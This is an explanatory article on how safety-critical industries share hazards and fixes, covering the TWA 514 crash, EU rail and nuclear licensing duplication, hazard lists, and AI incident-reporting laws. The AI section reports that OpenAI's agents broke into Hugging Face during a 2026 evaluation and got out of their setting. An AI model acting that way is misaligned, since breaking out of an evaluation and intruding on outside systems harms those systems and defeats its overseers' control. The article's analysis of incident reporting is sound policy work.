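# Sharing safety mitigations and hazard lists across organisations in safety-critical industries

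## What does it mean to share a hazard or a fix?

In aviation, nuclear power and several other dangerous industries, competing organisations tell one another what has gone wrong and how they fixed it. Some do this directly, some through a regulator, and some through a body they set up for the purpose. Some arrangements share only the hazard, while others also share a fix. The arrangements in American aviation owe much to a 1974 accident in Virginia, which happened six weeks after a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and survived.

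### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 was flying from Columbus, Ohio, to Washington National Airport when high crosswinds stopped landings there. The crew diverted to Dulles International Airport and prepared to approach runway 12 by radio beacon, which gives pilots direction and distance but no guidance on height. They were 44 nautical miles out, at 7,000 feet, when the controller cleared them for the approach without naming a minimum altitude. The captain took the minimum to be 1,800 feet, and the first officer started down at once. The aircraft hit the western slope of Mount Weather, about 25 miles from the airport, at roughly 1,670 feet. All 92 people aboard died.

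The 1,800 feet came from the approach chart, which has a plan view (the route from above) and a profile view (the descent from the side). The profile view covered only the last six miles, where 1,800 feet was the minimum. The plan view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet on the way to Round Hill, a navigation point about 18 miles from the airport. The captain noticed the higher figure during the descent, discussed it with his crew, and decided it did not apply to him because he was not on that segment of the route.

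The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, spent a year on the case. In its report, *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), three of the board's five members gave the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause. They traced that decision to unclear air traffic control procedures, which had left pilots and controllers with different ideas of who was keeping the aircraft clear of the ground. They listed as a contributing factor that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, had known of the confusion for several years and had not resolved it. The other two members dissented. They saw no problem with the terminology and thought that the controller had failed to apply a rule requiring an altitude limit, and that the pilot had failed to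 follow the chart or ask for clarification.

The investigators also learned about the earlier flight. In October 1974 its crew, expecting a different runway, received clearance for the same approach, descended to 1,800 feet, and landed normally. They realised only afterwards, when they went over the chart, that they had been at that height some 25 miles out, before Round Hill. The captain had seen 1,800 feet on the profile view and believed that the clearance allowed him to descend immediately. The NTSB did not name the airline, but the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, a later account of the accident, identifies it as United, as does NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996).

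United knew about the flight through a programme, started that January, that let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment. The airline investigated, spoke to FAA staff at the Dulles tower, and had several of its pilots read the chart, which they all did correctly. It saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA or to change its own procedures. It did send a notice, but only to its own crews, reminding them that the words "cleared for approach" generally leave a crew on its own and that nobody should start down to the final altitude without checking the other minimums.

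The NTSB found it "most unfortunate" that the October flight had not led to a wider warning, and the FAA writes that wider distribution might have prevented the accident. The TWA captain saw the 3,400-foot figure but reasoned that he could disregard it. United's notice addressed that exact reasoning, so it would have had a better chance of changing his mind than a general appeal to read charts carefully. The FAA's "might" seems right, though, because nobody can say whether he would have remembered the notice in turbulence, on an approach he had not planned to fly.

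### The terms

A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. The hazard at Dulles was the combination of a clearance with no altitude limit, given far from the airport, and a chart that showed crews only 1,800 feet in profile. It was present on every such arrival, even when no harm resulted. Half an hour before Flight 514, another airline's pilot received the same kind of clearance, was unsure how low he could go, and asked. The controller offered him an approach under radar guidance, and he landed safely. The October flight, by contrast, was a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

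An *incident report* is an account of a harmful event or near miss that someone sends to an authority or a common body. By that definition, it is doubtful that anyone filed one in October. The pilots reported to their employer, United, which then spoke to the tower. The official accounts do not quite agree on whether this counted as reporting the event to the FAA. The FAA writes that United did not report the event outside its own system, but a few lines later records the contact with the tower. In 1996, NASA counted that contact as notice to the FAA. Most likely, a local FAA office heard about one flight, and nobody there was responsible for telling other airlines. At the public hearing, FAA witnesses said they had not been aware that pilots might misunderstand the phrase.

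A *mitigation* is any measure that makes a hazard less likely to cause harm or reduces the harm it causes. The radar guidance the controller gave to the pilot who asked was a mitigation for that one flight. A *fix* is a specific mitigation, developed for an identified hazard, that another organisation could apply. United's notice was a fix. It contained nothing specific to United, so TWA could have printed it unchanged.

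A *shared hazard list* is a maintained list of known hazards that several organisations use in their own safety work. In 1974, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), American aviation had no system for passing details of a hazard to pilots at other carriers. An entry for the Dulles hazard would have put United's near miss beside two warnings the FAA already had, one from the US Air Force in 1967 and one from TWA itself in 1970. Read alone, each report could be mistaken for a question about wording.

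### From a near miss to a working fix

Margaryan, Littlejohn and Stanton describe what typically happens after an incident in a hazardous industry: someone reports it, investigators look for causes and recommend changes, and the organisation draws out general "learning points" to circulate. Dividing this sequence into seven links makes it easier to see where a warning gets lost.

| Link | What has to happen | The Dulles approach, October to December 1974 |
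|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone recognises that a condition or event was dangerous | The United crew goes over the chart after landing |
| Report | That person tells someone who can act | The crew reports to United's anonymous programme |
| Analyse | Someone works out the cause and who else is exposed | United investigates and sees no need for recommendations to the FAA |
| List the hazard | Someone records it where others will look | No common list exists |
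| Develop a fix | Someone works out a remedy that others could use | United writes its notice and discusses the timing of clearances with the tower |
| Distribute | The fix reaches everyone who has the hazard | Only United's crews receive the notice |
| Check | Someone confirms that people applied the fix and that it works | The controller clears Flight 514 much farther out than United had understood he would |

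The chain failed at distribution, because United did not warn other airlines. Secrecy does not seem to have been the reason. United had promised its pilots not to pass on anything that could identify them, but a reminder about reading charts would not have identified anyone. The airline judged the problem to be minor. Several of its pilots had read the chart correctly, so the October crew looked like an exception that was not worth reporting to competitors. But this was a poor test, because pilots who know that a colleague has just misread a chart, and are looking at it for that reason, will do better than a crew that meets it in cloud after a change of runway. The failure to distribute the warning therefore resulted from an error of analysis two or three links earlier in the chain.

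The last link also failed, though this gets less attention. United's representative left the tower with the understanding that controllers would in future issue this clearance about 30 miles from the airport, and would watch the flights on radar when other duties allowed. Flight 514 got its clearance at 44 miles. The local remedy would probably have worked if controllers had followed it. The TWA aircraft took nearly 20 miles to descend from 7,000 feet to 1,800, so a crew that made the same mistake at 30 miles, at the same rate of descent, would have crossed Mount Weather with thousands of feet to spare. The NTSB records the representative's understanding, but no written instruction to the controllers and no later check by United on what they were doing.

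### Reporting, exchange and the distribution of a fix

"Sharing safety information" may mean any of three activities. The Dulles case involved all three, though not all of them worked.

Companies and individuals can report a hazard upwards, to an authority that can require changes. TWA did this on 1 July 1970, when it wrote to the FAA that approach clearances without an altitude were potentially disastrous, and that pilots, controllers and inspectors had to agree completely on what a pilot could do after receiving one. The FAA replied that it was studying the problem. That December it sent its controllers an internal notice telling them to take care with such clearances and to follow the existing altitude rules. It cancelled the notice on 1 June 1971.

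Exchange between peers, such as one airline telling another about a hazard it has encountered, need not involve an authority. In October 1974, United had a hazard to report but no channel for telling other airlines about it.

Distributing a fix starts with whoever has a remedy and is complete only when everyone who faces the hazard has changed something, such as a device, chart, rule or habit. After the accident, the FAA distributed two fixes without relying on airlines to share information privately with each other. It directed the airlines to equip all their aircraft by December 1975 with ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft is closing on terrain. It also changed its procedures so that controllers would include altitude restrictions in clearances for approaches of this kind.

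An industry can be good at one of these and poor at the rest, and the history of TWA's own letter is the plainest example. By 1974 the controllers' manual contained an instruction to withhold an approach clearance, or attach an altitude limit to it, where terrain ruled out an unrestricted descent. FAA witnesses maintained that the instruction covered only "radar arrivals", a term the manual did not define, and that Flight 514 was not one. The NTSB majority thought the wording permitted this reading but held that controllers should have treated the flight as a radar arrival; the dissenters thought the rule plainly applied. TWA had reported the hazard more than four years before it lost the aircraft, and the FAA had a rule that addressed it, but the rule did not protect the flight. The dissenters added that other Dulles controllers had testified that they would have handled the flight in much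 the same way, which a check would have revealed.

A similar, more recent case comes from Reagan National Airport, near Washington. Christie (2025), in *Pilots warned of safety concerns at Reagan National Airport for decades*, counted at least 15 incident reports since 1991 in which pilots and controllers described aeroplanes and helicopters alarmingly close together near the airport. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided there. People had evidently reported the danger for more than thirty years and it remained, though the count does not show what the authorities did with each report.

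Reporting, exchange and distribution can each happen without the others because they depend on different things. Reporting depends on people not fearing punishment. Witnesses at the TWA hearing said that this fear led pilots and controllers to keep unsafe conditions to themselves. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, addresses it by offering confidentiality and a promise of no penalty. This encourages reports, but someone still has to make the fix, such as redrawing a chart. Exchange depends on companies trusting that what they tell a rival will not be used against them. Distribution depends on someone knowing which other organisations need the fix and having the money, the technical skill and usually the authority to change their equipment or procedures.

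Research outside aviation has reached similar conclusions. In *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), ESReDA, a European association of safety and reliability specialists, distinguishes several symptoms: under-reporting, weak learning from other organisations, ineffective follow-up of recommendations and failure to evaluate the actions taken. Jacobsson's *Methodology for Assessing Learning from Incidents* (2011) reported that companies in the process industry, which includes chemical plants, put considerable resources into reporting incidents and learning from them, but many signs suggested that they used only part of what the reports could teach them.

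The question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, several of which had similar failures in 2026. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, likens the AI industry to early aviation, with nearly every company trying to implement some safety measures but each appearing to work alone. That now somewhat overstates their isolation, because in March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement to share certain kinds of safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also draws distinctions close to those above, and warns that being able to receive reports does not mean being able to act on them. But by "incident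 response" the Forum means containing and recovering from an incident, mostly at the company where it happened. Its three categories do not include passing a fix from that company to the others, although the Forum says that shared information has already led to safety improvements at member firms and that it wants to distribute safety tools more widely.

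## How does fragmented regulation lead to duplicated work?

United's warning did not reach TWA even though both airlines had the same regulator and used the same charts. Many organisations that face a common hazard work under *fragmented regulation*, in which several authorities set separate rules, definitions and approvals for the same kind of system. A manufacturer that sells one locomotive in five countries may have to satisfy five safety authorities, and a company that offers one AI model worldwide may have to report incidents to several governments. Such fragmentation makes organisations repeat work when they compare reports, get a fix approved, or try to pass on what they have learned.

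### How separate rules repeat work

When regulators record incidents differently, companies in different countries can each end up investigating the same hazard from scratch. For example, one authority may collect reports of any event that could have caused harm, while its neighbour collects only reports of events that injured someone. A near miss then appears only in the first authority's files, and an analyst comparing the two sets cannot tell whether the second country is safer or just records fewer events. If the authorities also classify events differently, people are unlikely to notice when companies in both countries meet the same hazard.

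European railway officials faced a similar problem when they wanted to know which national rules were equivalent. They started with a single list of technical parameters, set up in 2009, under which every country had to file its rules for approving vehicles, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' history of its first twenty years (ERA, 2024). The Agency and the member states could then classify the rules and work out which ones a train approved elsewhere already satisfied.

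Approval processes also duplicate work. A company usually has to show a regulator that its fix works and does not create a new danger. Another country's regulator may require the proof in a different form, against a different standard, or from a different testing body. A company that adopts the fix in that country doesn't have to find it but does have to repeat the proof, which can be the larger part of the work in heavily regulated industries.

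Confidentiality rules can stop authorities from sharing safety findings across borders. If an authority promises confidentiality or freedom from penalty, as NASA's reporting system does, the promise does not bind an authority in another country, which may have to publish what it receives. The first authority therefore cannot share the report without risking a breach of that promise, and companies elsewhere have to discover the hazard themselves. Intellectual property rights can also limit the sharing of fixes. CER's *Simplification of the European Vehicle Authorisation Process* (2026), a position paper from the association of European railway companies, proposes a way to approve one modification for many fleets, but adds that the rules must respect operators' intellectual property in their solutions.

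### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Let *n* organisations face the same hazard. Each would spend *c* to find a fix alone and prove it to a regulator, or *a* to adapt a fix that another organisation has already found. If they all work alone, they spend *nc* between them. If one finds the fix and the rest adapt it, they spend *c* + (*n* − 1)*a*. Sharing therefore saves

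(*n* − 1)(*c* − *a*).

In an example with six companies, developing a fix independently takes 100 working days (*c*), with 40 spent finding the fix and 60 proving it. Adapting another company's fix takes 20 days. If the regulators accept the first company's proof, each later approval needs only a 10-day check, so the total time to adopt the fix (*a*) is 30 days. If every regulator requires the full proof, *a* is 80 days.

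| Arrangement | First company | Each of the other five | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company works alone | 100 days | 100 days | 600 days |
| They share the fix, but each regulator wants the full proof | 100 days | 80 days | 500 days |
| They share the fix, and regulators accept the first proof | 100 days | 30 days | 250 days |

Sharing saves 350 days when regulators rely on one another's work and 100 when they do not, even if the fix is equally good and the companies are equally willing to share it. Fragmentation reduces the saving by raising *a* towards *c*. Once *a* reaches *c*, a company has no financial reason to look at anyone else's fix.

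The calculation assumes that all six companies have the same hazard and that one fix suits them all. It leaves out the work of running the exchange, which reduces the saving. It also leaves out each company's incentive to wait for another to go first, since the first company spends 100 days and the others only 30.

The delay matters more than the extra working days, because an organisation remains exposed to the hazard until it has a fix. Suppose that the six companies, each working alone, would have an approved fix in use after 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 months. Their exposure would total 42 company-months. If the first company shares its fix after 2 months and the others each need one more month to adapt it and get it approved, the total falls to 17. With a 1 per cent chance of an accident in each company-month of exposure, the expected number of accidents falls from 0.42 to 0.17.

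This gain depends heavily on how soon the other fixes follow the first. If adaptation and approval took ten months instead of one, the borrowers would wait until month 12, and none would be protected sooner than by working alone. TWA could have received a notice to pilots in the six weeks before the Dulles crash, but not a change that needed a long approval.

### Europe's railway rules

Europe's railways developed as national systems. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2013) describes networks with different track gauges, electrification standards and signalling, and national rules that were often too complicated and hard to find out about. A company running a train across a border had to satisfy the rules on both sides. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/796* (2016) says a task force set up in 2011 heard of several cases in which manufacturers and operators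 had suffered from slow and costly vehicle approvals. The regulation sets out the principle that each vehicle should receive only one authorisation.

The EU reduced the number of national rail rules in stages. It wrote common technical specifications, at first only for high-speed lines, and extended them to the whole network from January 2015. A 2016 directive allowed a country to keep its own rule only if the rule covered a point the common specifications left open, a recognised local peculiarity, or the compatibility of vehicles with existing track and signalling. The Agency and the member states checked the existing rules against these criteria.

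The European Commission's *Progress made towards achieving interoperability of the Union rail system* (2025) counts 13,459 national rules in January 2016 and 796 in June 2024. ERA's history gives a fall from 14,300 to about 800 in January 2024. Both are reductions of about 94 per cent. The Commission's count includes the United Kingdom until the end of 2019, so a little of the reduction may come from the UK leaving the EU rather than from the repeal of rules. The Commission also calls the clean-up "still in its infancy", because ERA is still assessing the first set of rules that some countries submitted.

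Since June 2019, a company that needs approval to run a vehicle in more than one member state has applied once, to the Agency, through a single online portal. A company that needs approval for only one country can apply to either the Agency or the national authority. By June 2024, the Agency had received 7,627 applications for authorisation and the national authorities had received 5,557. In a press release marking five years of the new system, ERA (2024) reported 80,000 authorised vehicles.

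These figures show that the EU removed thousands of rules and that companies use the single procedure, but not how much work the reform saved. The companies that apply for approval are much less satisfied than the rule count would suggest. CER, citing a 2025 survey, writes that approval for upgrading a trainset fitted with ERTMS, the common European signalling system, takes one to four years, including the time spent preparing documents. The train earns nothing during that time. Europe's Rail (2026), an EU research partnership, reports a range of three months to more than four years and attributes part of the delay to duplicated work between national and European authorities. UNIFE (2026), which represents rail suppliers, says that few national authorities have formal agreements to ease approval across their shared borders, and that many of the existing agreements still require full compliance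 with national rules, which would leave *a* at 80 in the illustration.

A French case in CER's paper is the closest example of the problem of passing on a fix. Operators wanted to make the same change to the radios on thousands of vehicles of 132 types. They sorted the types into twelve groups, so an independent assessment body had to examine the change twelve times instead of 132. But the Agency's portal could not handle an application covering several types, so the operators still had to file 132 applications. CER expects several hundred applications for a planned automatic coupling between wagons, all for an identical change. In December 2025 the Agency presented an idea for a standard package that would address this, but the details are not yet settled.

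The French operators repeated their applications because the procedure covered only one vehicle type at a time. Abolishing national rules would not change that. A single authority can therefore cause much the same duplication as several if it approves each system separately and cannot approve a fix once for every system that needs it.

The Commission published an evaluation of the Agency in November 2025, and accounts of it differ in emphasis. ERA (2025) highlights the conclusion that the Agency is fit for purpose and adds clear value but lacks the resources for its growing list of tasks. Agence Europe's *National rules and conformity assessment bodies preventing ERA from playing its full role* reports that obsolete national rules were still holding the Agency back. According to EU Reporter's *EU railways*, complex procedures had limited the cost savings that the reform was supposed to bring.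 The Agency has an interest in the first account, and CER and UNIFE have an interest in further simplification. Still, their complaints are consistent with each other. The reform removed most of the separate rules but a smaller, unmeasured share of the repeated work.

### One reactor design, several licences

Nuclear regulators agree on far more than Europe's railway authorities once did, but the nuclear industry still complains of duplicated work. According to *Lessons from transport for reactor design harmonisation* (World Nuclear News, 2020), each national regulator usually carries out a full assessment of a reactor design, even if a regulator elsewhere has already reviewed and certified it.

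In *Different Interpretations of Regulatory Requirements*, Carson (2021) collected examples of these repeat assessments for the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international body. The examples came from EDF, Hitachi-GE, Rosatom and Westinghouse, each of which had tried to license one reactor design outside its home country. Carson sorted them under eight headings, including protection against several safety systems failing from one cause, ventilation layout, and where equipment is placed in relation to hazards such as fire or flood. Most examples compare the regulator in the design's home country with one abroad.

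All the countries involved start from the International Atomic Energy Agency's fundamental standards, but their regulators apply them differently. Each regulator decides which accidents a designer must plan for and what result is acceptable, and these decisions determine what equipment the plant needs. Some criteria are unwritten and may emerge from a discussion among officials or depend on how a particular inspector reads a requirement, so a vendor may not learn of them until well into the process.

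The vendor may then have to rewrite its safety case, the argument and evidence that the plant is safe, because the new regulator wants it in another form. It may also have to alter the reactor. Carson had expected regulators who set goals and leave the method to the designer to ask for only minor changes, but found several examples in which they had asked for extensive ones. Such changes can turn a design that a company has already built back into a first-of-a-kind project, with the usual costs and delays.

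Carson concludes that many of the changes had no clear effect on overall safety. This judgement deserves some caution because it comes from the companies that had to pay for the changes, and a regulator who demanded one would presumably disagree. The companies also supplied only cases in which different interpretations had led to significant changes or delays, so the examples show that the problem occurs with four major designs, but not how often.

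Design changes also make it harder to share fixes. If four countries build a reactor to the same design, a fix for a faulty valve at one plant will probably work at the others. If each country has its own version, engineers must first check whether the valve sits in the same place, does the same job and depends on the same power supply. Each design change required for a licence therefore raises *a* for every later fix.

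Aviation uses *mutual recognition* instead. The authority in the country where an aircraft is designed assesses it in full, and other authorities rely on most of that assessment and check only selected points themselves. Each additional authority therefore saves the difference between a full assessment and a check. In the illustration, that was 50 days for each of five companies, or 250 in all. The saving on a real aircraft depends on how far the second authority trusts the first, since re-examining everything would save nothing. Carson describes a similar proposal from the nuclear industry, in which regulators would assess designs jointly, or validate one another's assessments where appropriate.

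CER wants railways to adopt another aviation practice, in which organisations with suitable staff and procedures approve their own modifications up to a defined limit and an outside body audits them periodically. An operator with a proven fix could then install it without a separate application for every vehicle type. This would save time even in a country with only one regulator, but fewer outsiders would look at each change.

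### What separate regulators are good for

If one regulator misses a certain flaw one time in ten, two such regulators working independently will both miss it only one time in a hundred. A second assessment of a reactor can therefore be a safeguard, and abolishing it to save money removes that protection. A single authority's mistake can also affect every country that relies on it. Other countries had largely relied on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, which covered its flawed flight-control software, although China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

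This arithmetic overstates the benefit of multiple reviews, however, because regulators are not fully independent. They start from the same international standards and read documents from the same vendor, so an error in those documents may mislead them both. And if one regulator finds a flaw and orders a change to the reactors on its own territory, reactors elsewhere keep the flaw unless their regulators hear about it. The benefit therefore depends on regulators sharing their findings, which fragmented rules make difficult.

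Joint reviews are meant to reduce duplicated paperwork while preserving a second opinion. The vendor answers many of the questions only once, and each country can still reach its own decision. *Collaboration*, an industry opinion piece in World Nuclear News, reports that joint reviews by the Canadian and American nuclear regulators have identified areas of difference similar to those in Carson's study.

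The railways show both the risk and the benefit of a common specification. ERTMS, which replaces separate national signalling systems, has contained mistakes. ERA's history mentions substantial corrections to successive versions and says that people will always find more mistakes in a product based on software. A company that follows a faulty specification builds in the fault, whatever country it is in. But ERA can correct the common text once for everybody, whereas a mistake shared by twenty national rulebooks would have needed twenty corrections. The trains and lines already built to the old text still need updating one by one.

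ERA also found that equipment certified to the common specification did not always work on track certified to it, so operators still had to test particular trains on particular lines. Since 2019, ERA has collected the required tests from the companies that run the tracks and published them. Some repeated work is necessary because the systems differ. National rules can be necessary for the same reason. ERA considers them essential for managing older national signalling until the common system replaces it, and warns that missing or hidden rules also create safety risks.

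A single rule can also fit some projects badly. EU countries may ask the Commission for permission not to apply a common railway specification to a project. They made 102 such requests between 2009 and 2015 and 228 between 2017 and 2023, and requests concerning signalling rose from 25 to 163. The Commission takes this increase as a sign that the signalling specification is difficult to put into practice, though it may partly reflect the fact that the specifications have covered more lines since 2015. The Commission says the increase in requests has added considerably to its own workload and the Agency's.

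On balance, the arguments for separate regulators support keeping more than one review of a dangerous system. They are much weaker support for having each reviewer use different definitions or require the same evidence in a different format, since neither makes flaws easier to see.

### Incident-reporting laws for AI

AI developers have met fragmented regulation mainly in incident-reporting laws. These laws require developers to tell an authority about certain events, but not to get a separate approval for each fix. Repeated approvals, the most burdensome form of duplication for trains and reactors, therefore hardly affect AI developers yet, but differences in definitions and in how reports are handled do.

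In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) compared reporting systems in nine American industries to draw lessons for AI. They found no agreed definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. They counted four jurisdictions that required reports specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. China requires companies to report "illegal content", while California requires reports of certain safety and security incidents, so a combined total would mean very little. New York will join them when its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 summary by Mondaq, a legal news service.

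The gaps in these laws became visible in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published that September by the AI governance research centre GovAI, examines how the American state laws and the EU's rules would deal with such events. The table combines its findings with Wei and Heim's description of the two laws already in place.

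| | California, SB 53 | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Certain safety and security incidents | "Serious incidents" |
| Who receives the reports | The state government, which must also provide a hotline for the public | National regulators, under Article 73 |
| What happened after the Hugging Face breach | Officials said it did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting | OpenAI notified EU authorities |
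| Whether lessons go to other developers | The breach triggered no duty to report, so the law gave officials no report to learn from | Developers have no duty to share lessons routinely across the industry |

The same event was therefore reported to the authorities on one side of the Atlantic but fell below the reporting threshold on the other. Anyone who later compares Californian and European records will find the incident in only one of them, even though it involved a Californian company. Neither law gave other developers a way to learn how the agents had got out or what might have stopped them. Nor do the EU rules require an independent outside investigation. OpenAI and others investigated voluntarily, and GovAI says such inquiries produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited.

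GovAI argues that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI firms and the companies their agents had breached. The first of its seven recommendations would extend what developers must report to near misses, and the second would add incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The second would matter even if lawmakers adopted nothing else, because the Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation.

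The next three measures are meant to make investigations possible and reliable. Governments would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, more dependable ways of tracing an action to the AI agent that took it, and the preservation of specified data. These would give investigators more than an ordinary incident report does. Investigators have little evidence to work with if they cannot tell which agent acted or if the developer has already deleted the records.

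GovAI's sixth recommendation is to pilot safe harbours, which would protect developers who report early and candidly. This responds to what Wei and Heim consider a fundamental difficulty, that few reporting systems can both promote learning and hold companies to account, because companies that expect a fine will keep quiet. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two purposes. GovAI would instead try to encourage candour alongside mandatory reporting, which probably depends on developers trusting the protection. A pilot is a sensible way to test this, although a safe harbour in California would do little to reassure a company that feared an EU penalty for the same admission.

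Only the seventh recommendation deals directly with fixes. Developers would have to plan how to correct their failures, someone would check that they had carried out the plans, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. This covers distribution and checking, the two steps that failed at Dulles. But the seven headings do not include a common definition of an incident, so California, New York and the EU could each adopt all seven recommendations and still collect reports that nobody could compare.

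Separate authorities can still share records. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) discuss a "federated" arrangement, in which governments, companies and non-profits would run their own reporting systems but use one reporting standard. American aviation does something like this for collisions between aircraft and wildlife. One central system supplies most of the reports in an FAA database, and at least ten others supply the rest. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91 per cent of collisions were being reported. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the database and added details to another 7 per cent that someone else had also submitted.

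## How is a shared hazard list built and used?

The FAA can combine wildlife-strike reports from separate systems because everyone who files one knows what a bird strike is. Most hazards are harder to describe consistently, so an industry that wants to pool its knowledge needs an agreed list. Machine designers, accident analysts and regulators want such lists for different purposes, so they have made different ones.

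### Who keeps the lists

Designers use a shared list as a starting point. ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, has an annex of example hazards, from crushing and electric shock to noise and awkward posture. Expert committees then write narrower standards for single types of machine. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, covers the "significant hazards", which are those a robot designer has to act on. A company building its first robot can therefore begin with what other manufacturers have learned.

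The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), an American military standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, has contractors compile a preliminary hazard list early in development if the contract calls for one. The standard contains no ready-made list, and contractors build theirs from accident reports, hazard records and lessons learned from similar and older systems. Each entry needs at least a short description and a cause. As the customer, the government has access to each contractor's hazard records and keeps the right to use them, so it can pass one contractor's findings to the next.

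Accident analysts sort past events into categories. In 1999 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) set up a joint team to write a common set. CAST brings together the US government, airlines and manufacturers, and ICAO is the UN's aviation agency. According to *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)*, a reference page about the team, the lack of standard descriptions had limited what organisations could analyse and share, and existing schemes often had no place for hazards from new technology. The team's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) has 36 categories, including "other" and "unknown". Most of them name events, such as loss of control in flight, rather than hazards in the strict sense. Ice on the wings, for example, is a hazard that analysts can file under loss of control because it can lead to one.

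Regulators keep lists of unsolved problems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) maintains a portfolio of safety issues, which it reviews with national authorities and the industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept a list of "generic issues" since the 1970s. These are possible weaknesses in its own rules, so one issue may affect many reactors.

### A robot hazard from first entry to sign-off

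The entry below is invented, but its fields and ratings follow MIL-STD-882E. In it, a factory is installing a robot arm that packs boxes behind a fence, and workers have to go inside the fence whenever a box jams.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The arm can start moving while a worker is inside the fence |
| Causes | A colleague restarts the line; the software resumes by itself after a power cut |
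| Possible accident | The arm crushes the worker |
| Initial risk | Severity 1 (catastrophic), probability C (occasional): high |
| Chosen mitigation | A worker must take a key from the control panel to open the gate, and the arm has no power without the key |
| Target risk | Severity 1, probability E (improbable): medium |
| Verification | Engineers remove the key in every operating mode and measure how long the arm takes to stop |
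| Applies to | One model of arm, with one version of the control software |
| Acceptance | A named official signs for the remaining risk |

The ratings come from a grid of four severity levels and six probability levels. "Catastrophic" includes any accident that could kill. "Occasional" means likely to happen at some time in the life of one robot, and "improbable" generally means a chance below one in a million. A hazard that could kill is always rated at least medium risk unless the designers remove it altogether. The sixth probability level, "eliminated", applies only to hazards that have been removed, so designers cannot use it for hazards they have addressed only with training or warnings.

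Designers have to consider mitigations in a fixed order, starting with the most effective. The best would be a feeder that workers can clear from outside the fence, so that nobody needs to go in. If that is not feasible, the designers might choose a lighter, slower arm. Protective devices, such as the key, come next, followed by warnings, such as a horn. Signs, procedures, training and protective clothing come last, and the Department of Defense advises against relying on them alone when an accident could kill or seriously injure someone. By this ordering, United's notice about the Dulles approach was the weakest kind of fix, and the ground proximity warning systems that the FAA later required were one step better.

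The causes, the software version and the test let engineers at another factory find out whether their own robot arm has the same fault and whether the same fix works. They would learn little from the words "risk of crushing" alone.

### Adding, wording and closing an entry

A list that includes everything becomes hard to use. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) includes a category only if people commonly report such events or the events are uncommon but important. According to the ATSB's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology*, this is because simple coding greatly improves data quality.

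The joint aviation team has added categories over the years. Bird strikes, previously counted as "other", got their own category in 2008, and navigation errors and medical emergencies followed in 2013. Each addition makes old and new figures harder to compare, since somebody has to recode the earlier events. EASA added two issues to its portfolio for 2026: fire in parts of an aircraft that the crew cannot reach during flight, and synthetic jet fuel that does not meet its specification (*EPAS Volume III 'Safety Risk Portfolios' 2026 Edition*, 2025). At the NRC, staff or members of the public may propose an issue.

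The wording of an entry affects how often it appears to occur. Under the aviation taxonomy, an engine failure followed by a loss of control belongs in both categories. But if a failed component has made the aircraft uncontrollable, analysts are supposed to record only the component failure. In *Changes in Frequency of the Severity and Type of Aviation Accidents*, a study for NASA, Evans (2020) deliberately departed from this rule to capture every loss of control, whatever its cause. Both choices are reasonable, but they produce different totals for the same accidents.

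Two groups can disagree about what belongs under a heading even without such a departure. "Controlled flight into terrain" means a crew flew an aircraft into the ground without losing control of it, as happened to TWA Flight 514. Evans counted nine such accidents at US airlines between 1987 and 2016. ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*, which uses CAST's accident data, has 11 between 1987 and 2000. The counts probably differ partly because Evans used a computer program to assign categories from the codes in the NTSB's database, with a review of many of the complicated cases, whereas CAST picks one principal category for each accident.

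Once a regulator lists an issue, someone has to act on it. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* sets out 129 actions against the main risks in the portfolio, including 15 new ones. Another 31 were completed in 2025. ICAO's *EUR Regional Aviation Safety Plan (RASP) 2026-2028* (2025) includes a typical example, an action for countries to adopt tools for assessing safety management. It makes the national aviation authorities responsible and gives them until 2027 to start using the tools and until 2028 to provide feedback. An implementation report will track progress, but the field for related safety indicators is marked "n/a", so officials will be able to tell from this record whether the authorities adopted the tools, but not whether flying became safer.

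The NRC closes issues in several ways. It may drop one that fails its screening criteria, as it did with a proposal to improve public participation in licensing hearings. Its staff had written in 1986 that a solution was available, but in 2011 the agency decided not to pursue such items because they did not concern safety (NRC's *Task VD licensing process improve public and intervenor participation hearing process*). If an issue passes screening, the NRC assesses the risk and possible new requirements. Under NRC's *Generic Issues Program* (2001), the programme included verifying that plants had applied a new requirement and that it worked. NRC's *Generic Issues Program* (2015) lets officials transfer an issue to another regulatory programme, so it may leave the list before any plant has changed anything. The US military standard is stricter because it requires a contractor to record evidence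 that each chosen mitigation is in place and effective.

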